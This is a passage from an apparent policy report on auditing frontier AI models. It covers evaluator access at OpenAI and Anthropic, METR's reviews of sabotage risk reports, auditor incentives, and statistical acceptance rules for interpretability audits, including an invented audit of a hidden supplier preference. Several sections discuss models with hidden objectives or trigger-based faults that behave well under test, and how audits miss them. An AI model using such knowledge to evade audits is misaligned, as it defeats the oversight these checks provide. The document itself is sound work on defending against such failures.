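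Of the four assessments, OpenAI describes only Goodfire's as an analysis of model internals. It is meant to help OpenAI monitor training and find and fix faults. That may well make the models safer, but it is closer to consulting than to verification. An outsider could not cite it to confirm an absence claim unless Goodfire published its fidelity figures, its error rates and the limits of its access.

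Critics say the terms fall short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees who are not on an approved list. According to Mother Jones, METR argued in October that outside experimenters should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

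OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It adds that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors get some of the resources its own researchers use, including checkpoints, source code and training data.

Apollo's agreement deals with unwelcome findings in more detail. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove information because it is confidential, but not just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits the conclusions. A verifier of an interpretability-based audit could use a similar clause to report experiments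 that the developer did not allow.

### The dispute over staff who spoke with evaluators

Even generous access terms help little if employees are afraid to talk. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety and alignment researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Balesni and Korbak believe OpenAI fired them for how they communicated with outside evaluators.

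Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him only verbally, and without details, that it was firing him for his communication with METR. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any intellectual property. Wang wrote that the reason in her case was access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed this access for work and had been unable to get it removed.

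OpenAI disputes the researchers' account. In Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says a thorough investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. OpenAI said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. It told NPR that each of the three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond work with an outside evaluator. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company gave no more specific reasons. METR declined to comment to NPR.

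The public evidence does not settle who is right, but it shows that the two sides disagree about what staff could properly share, which is a practical problem for any verifier. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak to outsiders. Before an audit begins, the developer should state in writing what employees may discuss with the verifier and promise not to punish those who follow these rules. The audit report should list the people the verifier asked to interview but could not.

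### What outsiders have been able to check

In October 2025, METR published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic had given METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of the report. Seeing both lets a reviewer judge whether the public version leaves out anything that would change a reader's mind.

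For Claude Opus 4.6, METR again worked from an unredacted report and other internal materials. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have improved it in places. The review has two versions because Anthropic revised its report between February 11 and March 3. METR promised a further update if the public text changed in ways that affected METR's opinions.

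Another review examined Anthropic's claims about AI systems that automate research. METR received answers to more than two dozen questions and a draft of an internal review. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the report under review relied substantially on non-public evidence, including Anthropic's own test suites and internal monitoring. METR tried to mark each conclusion that depended on such evidence so that readers could see which ones they can't check.

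A reviewer can find weak arguments, missing evidence and misleading redactions by reading documents and asking questions. But the reviewer has to run the model to find a feature that an SAE never learned, or a false statement in an NLA text if everyone at the company believed it.

METR ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol only through an API when it evaluated the model in June 2026. METR (2026) lists access to the final version, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, a guide to the test set-up and answers to a questionnaire. None of these would have let METR read or change the model's activations. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. Developers had similar control over METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). They provided their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, and approved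 which non-public information METR could disclose.

Verifiers may also get more material than they can analyze themselves. According to Mother Jones, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

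A verifier of NLA readings would face the same difficulty, because Anthropic's audit of Opus 4.8 covered tens of thousands of episodes. The verifier could check a random sample of the AI's judgements by hand. If 300 judgements contain no errors, the error rate is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence. But ruling out a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, which could explain Anthropic's 5% figure, would take about 3,000 judgements with no false alarms, all on readings known to contain no reasoning about graders. Even then, the NLA text could be false, because this check tests only whether the AI read it correctly.

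### Funding, auditor shopping and false reassurance

*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture for its evaluation, although Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies also have a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which evaluators argue that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own criteria rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic, but it still has a reason to keep a valuable partner happy.

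METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although companies give it access to their models and free use of them. METR has acknowledged that these benefits still give it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies hold all the bargaining power and can almost dictate the terms. He thinks only a legal requirement for outside evaluations, with rules on how extensive they must be, would change this.

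In *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, Scholl argues that a market for auditors could make matters worse. He is responding to a proposal from the nonprofit Fathom for the government to set safety standards and license private organisations to certify developers. Developers who chose to take part would gain some protection from legal liability.

Scholl compares this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. Honest agencies would have lost business at once, while the penalties for bad ratings came years later and never threatened the agencies' survival. Scholl expects AI auditors to compete on speed and price in the same way and to check no more than the government requires. Buyers might not object, because much of the harm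 from an unsafe model could fall on other people.

Supporters can point out that the government could revoke the licence of an organisation that failed to meet its standards. Scholl answers that the rating agencies also had government certification. Brundage and colleagues propose stronger protections: public disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and a body that audits the auditors. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit.

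These measures address part of Scholl's objection, but the strongest measure applies only at a level that isn't yet feasible. At AAL-2, a developer could still choose and pay its auditor. Assigning auditors at random would prevent developers from shopping for one, but Scholl points out that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to make auditors improve.

Testing auditors on models with known faults could ease this trade-off. The licensing body could regularly give every auditor the same set of altered models and publish how many faults each auditor found and how many false alarms it raised. This would expose lenient auditors within months instead of years. The body could still assign audits at random, but give more of them to auditors with better results. The tests would work only if the faults stayed secret and changed often, because auditors would otherwise learn to find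 those faults and little else.

Testing auditors on implanted faults would not remove the danger of false reassurance, because an auditor who finds those may still miss natural ones. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, the nonprofit that took part in the Hugging Face investigation, told NPR that it is very hard to make evaluation results informative beyond the settings tested. He also sees fairly strong evidence that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Conrad Stosz of Transluce considers evaluations among the best evidence available about the safety of AI models. Auditors can reflect both points by publishing the level of assurance, the access they received and their measured error rates next to every conclusion, so that a certificate doesn't imply more than the tests established.

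## Combining the checks into a decision

The checks on an audit give results in different forms: nats for splice cost, a percentage for sensitivity, and a yes or no for a matching hash. Whoever accepts or rejects the audit needs a rule for turning these results into a decision. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to apply criteria that the auditor defines in advance, but acknowledge that nobody has yet produced detailed criteria that everyone accepts. Each audit therefore needs its own rule for now.

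### Writing the rule before the results

An acceptance rule has five parts:

1. The claim, in the exact words that the audit report will use, with the model version.
2. The input population: which sessions the claim covers, and how the auditor samples them.
3. The measures, with every setting that could change a result, such as the layer or the type of ablation.
4. A threshold for each measure, and which end of the confidence interval has to clear it.
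5. What happens on failure: the wording of the conclusion, any limits on the model's use, and whether the developer may try again.

An auditor who has already seen the results can often find a setting that gives the desired answer. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that the choice of scoring method could create or reverse an apparent safety finding. It describes pre-registration, the practice of publishing such choices beforehand, as virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation.

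*Located but Not Releasable* (2026) is a strict example of setting decision rules in advance. Before taking any measurements, the researchers archived the hash of a file containing their thresholds, test sets, seeds, statistics and the wording of the conclusion for each possible outcome. They never lowered a threshold afterwards. Their first three tests all failed, and each failure determined what they did next.

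The fourth part matters because a small sample can meet a threshold by luck. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, therefore requires the lower confidence limit to reach the threshold. If an audit finds the fault in 19 of 20 altered models, its observed sensitivity is 95%, but the lower limit is about 78%.

Auditors need to choose the input population as carefully as the thresholds. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) points out that a clean result on one kind of input puts no upper bound on failures with another kind. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries.

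### Setting thresholds from the cost of a wrong acceptance

Kaur derives the threshold from two judgements. One is *L*, the cost of accepting a faulty model divided by the cost of needlessly rejecting a good one. The other is *O*, the odds of a fault before the audit. Accepting the model makes sense only if the odds of a fault after the audit are at most 1/*L*. With *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false-positive rate, a clean result has to satisfy:

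(1 − *s*)/(1 − *f*) ≤ 1/(*L* × *O*)

The table assumes a 10% chance of a fault before the audit (*O* = 1/9) and a false-positive rate of 5%. The last column gives the number of altered models the auditor would have to test, finding the fault in every one, to show that sensitivity with 95% confidence.

| Cost of wrong acceptance relative to wrong rejection | Sensitivity needed | Altered models needed |
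|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5% | 2 |
| 20 | 57.3% | 6 |
| 100 | 91.5% | 34 |
| 1,000 | 99.1% | about 350 |

Both inputs are open to dispute, but if the rule states them, anyone who disagrees can redo the calculation.

Absence claims usually need stricter thresholds than presence claims because wrongly accepting them does more harm. People stop looking for the fault, and the model goes into use with it. When an auditor wrongly accepts a presence claim, the developer looks for a problem that isn't there, and further tests will probably reveal the error. Some presence claims also need a strict threshold, such as one that would lead a company to withdraw a good model.

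The same audit also tends to give stronger evidence that a fault is present than that it is absent. In the AuditBench example, with a sensitivity of 47% and a false-positive rate of 5%, a positive finding multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.47/0.05 = 9.4, while a clean result only roughly halves them. Even a positive finding raises a 10% chance of a fault to only 51%, so it still needs confirmation.

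### How many clean trials a threshold takes

If a model fails in a share *p* of trials, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.99%. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces such bounds to statistical papers from 1934 and 1983. A limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 trials without a failure, and a limit of 0.01% requires about 30,000. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, too few even for 0.1%.

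A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%. To allow one failure and still show a rate below 1%, an auditor needs 473 trials and has to choose that number beforehand. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) notes that the rule of three assumes a fixed *n* and that the count has to start again when the mix of tasks changes.

Repeated attempts are a greater danger. A model that fails 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of passing all 300 trials. If the developer can start over ten times and report only the best attempt, the chance rises to about 40%. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* therefore counts every audit that anyone starts, finished or not, toward a fixed limit on the total chance of a false pass. If ten attempts share a 5% limit equally, each would need 528 trials without a failure.

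The formula also requires independent trials. Suppose the auditor collects ten replies to each of 30 prompts. Kaur uses a standard correction, which divides the number of replies by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of replies per prompt and ρ is the correlation between them. With ρ = 0.1, the 300 replies count as about 158 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to about 1.9%. If replies to the same prompt always agreed, there would be only 30 independent trials and the limit would be 9.5%. Kaur treats the correction as a rough guide and recommends a statistical model of the correlation for the final figure. Similarly, 300 NLA readings from ten transcripts do not count as 300 independent trials, because readings from the same transcript can be correlated.

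Developers' published counts often have this problem. According to *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), one OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, and one Anthropic result counted tasks that were each attempted 30 times. Neither count can be used directly in the formula.

Even many trials on one model provide little evidence about other models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that replies from one model version share the same parameters and training history. They can be independent samples of that model's behaviour, but not of the behaviour of models in general. If 300 trials on one model are clean, its failure rate is probably below 1%. But for a claim about the developer's whole range of models, *n* is 1 because the auditor has tested only one, and the formula gives a limit of 95%. Even if the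 auditor picked that model at random, almost all the others could be faulty.

The same reasoning applies to sensitivity, where each trial is an altered model rather than a run of the audit. Sensitivity also depends on the type of fault. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent looked for biases that researchers had implanted in clinical models. It found racial bias most often, then gender bias, then age bias, so a sensitivity measured on one of these would have been wrong for the others.

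### A weighted score or a pass on every check

One way to combine the results is a composite, which averages them into a single number. In August 2026, Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, proposed a composite called the Trust Score. It grades explainers, which are tools that estimate how much each input feature contributed to a prediction:

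*T* = α*R* + β*F*, with α + β = 1

*R*, or robustness, measures how little the explanation changes when someone adds slight noise to the input. *F*, a version of fidelity, compares the model's prediction before and after the most important features are replaced by their averages. By default, each counts for half.

The researchers tested the score on 253 records about malnutrition in Madagascar, using three kinds of model and two explainers, SHAP and LIME. XGBoost had an almost perfect AUC of 0.992, yet for some records SHAP gave every feature an importance of zero, which explained nothing about the model's predictions.

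The researchers noticed the problem because the all-zero explanations broke the robustness calculation. They fixed the calculation by adding a tiny constant to every importance value. Two all-zero explanations then count as identical, and therefore as perfectly robust. XGBoost with SHAP got a robustness of 0.978 and a Trust Score of 0.799, the third highest of the six original model-explainer pairs. With α = 0.8, its Trust Score would have been 0.906, the highest of the six. Readers can't detect this defect from the 0.799, although Ralinirina and colleagues write that the score captures such defects in a single number.

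The other half of the Trust Score, *F*, is one minus the relative change in the prediction, so it is high when removing the chosen features changes little. The paper describes a high *F* as the opposite, a sign that those features matter to the model. For XGBoost, *F* was 0.620 whether the researchers removed 3 or 82 of the 83 features. They warn that the Trust Score should be used with caution when a model is overfitted, and they report both components, which makes these problems visible. The study audited only 30 records.

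Choosing better weights would not solve the general problem. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a short proof that any weighted average can give a higher score to the system that is worse on a critical measure. Suppose sensitivity has a weight of 0.2. An audit that scores 0 on sensitivity and 1 on everything else gets 0.8, which is higher than the score of an audit that gets 0.7 on every measure.

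The alternative is to require a pass on every check. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) uses such a rule for deployment decisions. It takes the minimum of all the components, so strength in one cannot make up for the absence of another. This suits an audit whose conclusion depends on several conditions all being met. For example, excellent fidelity doesn't help if the audited model isn't the deployed one.

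Composite scores make it easy to compare many candidates, reflect how well each did, and prevent one noisy measure from deciding the outcome alone. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the last point against using the minimum, which a single badly calibrated component can dominate, and proposes a geometric mean as a compromise. For scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.70, the minimum 0.10 and the geometric mean 0.52.

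Requiring an audit to pass every check also leads to more wrong refusals. If a sound audit has a 5% chance of failing each of seven independent checks, it has a 30% chance of failing at least one. Adding checks does not increase wrong acceptances in the same way, because an audit with one real defect still has to pass the check for that defect. The remedy for wrong refusals is to use larger samples, which narrow the confidence intervals, rather than to lower the thresholds.

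Some rules combine a weighted score with mandatory checks. The code in *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing guide for companies, requires a weighted score of at least 0.8 and a full pass on safety and factual correctness. For an interpretability-based audit, the auditor should require a pass on every check that a claim depends on, and use a composite score only to choose between descriptions that have passed them all.

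### An invented audit from start to finish

The following audit is invented, including all its numbers. A retailer uses an AI assistant that recommends suppliers to its buyers. When Supplier A is one of several options, the assistant recommends it 62% of the time, and the retailer wants to know whether the assistant secretly favours it. The developer offers an audit based on an SAE, with two claims:

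- **Presence claim:** fast delivery is one reason why the assistant recommends Supplier A.
- **Absence claim:** the assistant has no preference for Supplier A beyond what the offers and the buyer's request justify.

The input population is all buyers' requests from the past three months in which Supplier A was an option. The verifier draws 300 different requests at random for each check that needs them. Repeating a few requests many times would be worse, because repeats of one prompt cannot reveal the effect of its wording. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) makes this point about tests of brand recommendations.

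The retailer puts the chance of a hidden preference at 10% before the audit, and considers a wrong acceptance 100 times as bad as a wrong refusal. The check behind the absence claim therefore needs a sensitivity of at least 91.5%. To measure that sensitivity, the verifier trains 34 copies of the assistant to favour different suppliers in different circumstances. It trains them by distillation from models trained with DPO, the method that made habits hardest to find in experiments on small models. The retailer sets the fidelity thresholds itself.

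Limits in brackets are for 95% confidence.

| Check | Claim that needs it | Threshold | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed weights match audited weights | Both | Attested hashes match | Match | Pass |
| Splice cost on buyers' requests | Both | At most 0.10 nats | 0.06 (upper limit 0.07) | Pass |
| Proxy recommends the same supplier as the original | Both | At least 95% of requests | 292 of 300 (lower limit 95.2%) | Pass |
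| "Fast delivery" feature reappears in an SAE with a new seed | Presence | Both similarities above 0.7 | 0.83 and 0.79 | Pass |
| Switching off that feature lowers Supplier A's share more than switching off random features | Presence | At least 10 points more | 19 points (lower limit 12) | Pass |
| Requests with signs of an unjustified preference | Absence | Below 1% | 0 of 300 (upper limit 0.99%) | Pass |
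| False-positive rate on harmless copies | Absence | At most 5% | 0 of 59 (upper limit 4.95%) | Pass |
| Sensitivity on altered copies | Absence | At least 91.5% | 12 of 34 (lower limit 22%) | **Fail** |
| Verifier repeats the readings and the intervention | Both | Same verdicts | Same verdicts | Pass |

The retailer accepts the presence claim because every check that claim depends on has passed. It refuses the absence claim only because the sensitivity check failed. The SAE reproduces the model well on buyers' requests, but an auditor who reads its features misses most of the implanted preferences.

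The clean search of 300 requests does not change this. It puts an upper limit on how often the method would report signs of a preference, but the method reported none in 22 of the 34 copies that had one. Even if the method's true sensitivity is the observed 35%, the clean result lowers the chance of a hidden preference only from 10% to about 7%.

An equally weighted composite score would have hidden the failure. The absence claim passed six of its seven checks, so it would have scored 0.86, above the 0.8 threshold in *AI Assurance*.

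A more lenient retailer would gain little from the audit either. With a 10% prior, a retailer that considers a wrong acceptance less than 9 times as bad as a wrong refusal would use the assistant without an audit. If the sensitivity is at its lower limit of 22% and the false-positive rate is 5%, the clean result raises that threshold only to about 11, so it would change the decision only for a retailer whose ratio is between 9 and about 11.

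The rule already contains the wording for this outcome: "The audit found no hidden preference for Supplier A. The method missed 22 of 34 implanted preferences, so this result does not establish that there is none." A manager must also approve large orders from Supplier A for the time being. The developer may try again only with a different method and new altered copies, and both attempts together must stay within the 5% error budget.

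### Whether internal evidence should decide deployment

The retailer still has to decide whether to keep using the assistant. In May 2026, Konrad and colleagues argued that mechanistic evidence helps explain how a system works but cannot settle whether to use it. In their view, permission should depend on whether a particular use has clear limits, independent checks, monitoring, a responsible person, a route for appeals and a way to withdraw the system. They use the term "open-box fallacy" for treating mechanistic evidence as the deciding condition.

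They give two main reasons. First, a model's abilities vary between similar tasks, so a general account of the model does not justify a specific use. In one field experiment they cite, AI helped consultants with many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one beyond its abilities. Second, societies license experts such as surgeons without knowing how their minds work, relying instead on evidence of competence, supervision, liability and the possibility of losing the licence.

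Konrad and colleagues also cite a clinical study in which hazards were detected 53 percentage points better from a model's internal representations than from its outputs. This shows that information inside a model need not affect what the model does, and that finding the information may not be enough to correct the model. The study is weaker evidence against audits, because an auditor who finds a hazard missing from the output has learned something useful.

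One reason to require internal evidence is that a test of outputs can show that a prompt defeats a safeguard, but not why the safeguard failed or which components were responsible (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) draws on experience in safety-critical industries to argue that behavioural tests of a black-box model cannot on their own justify a deployment where a failure would be very serious.

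Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, puts the argument in mathematical form. Suppose a model behaves badly only on certain trigger inputs, which make up a share ε of the test inputs but a larger share δ of real use. If *D* is the extra harm on those inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1, then for any way of estimating the real risk from *m* random tests, there is a model for which:

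expected error ≥ (δ*D*/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

If triggers make up one in 10,000 test inputs but half of the inputs in real use, and *D* is 1, the error after 1,000 tests is still at least 0.11. Srivastava concludes that worst-case assurance needs other safeguards, including interpretability and monitoring.

Srivastava's proof supports access to real sessions as much as access to internals, because only the white-box auditor in the proof can sample real use. An auditor who saw only the outputs of real sessions would encounter the trigger in half of them. White-box access helps only if the probe recognises the trigger. The sample size Srivastava calculates grows with the inverse square of the probe's quality, so a probe a tenth as good needs 100 times as many samples.

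The two sides disagree less than the phrase "open-box fallacy" suggests. Konrad and colleagues accept that inspecting internals is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives, and that such evidence is necessary where no other signal is reliable. Their comparison with surgeons is weakest for deceptive objectives, because a surgeon's failures usually show in the results, whereas a model with a hidden objective might behave well whenever it recognises a test.

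Deployment should therefore require internal evidence when the danger is a hidden objective whose effects people could not detect and correct in time, and that evidence should count only if the audit method's sensitivity has been measured. The hypothetical retailer can compare every recommendation with the available prices and delivery times, which would expose a costly preference whatever its cause, and it can switch the assistant off. It could reasonably keep using the assistant under those conditions, even though it has refused the absence claim. If the assistant could sign long contracts without review, that refusal should be enough reason to stop using it.
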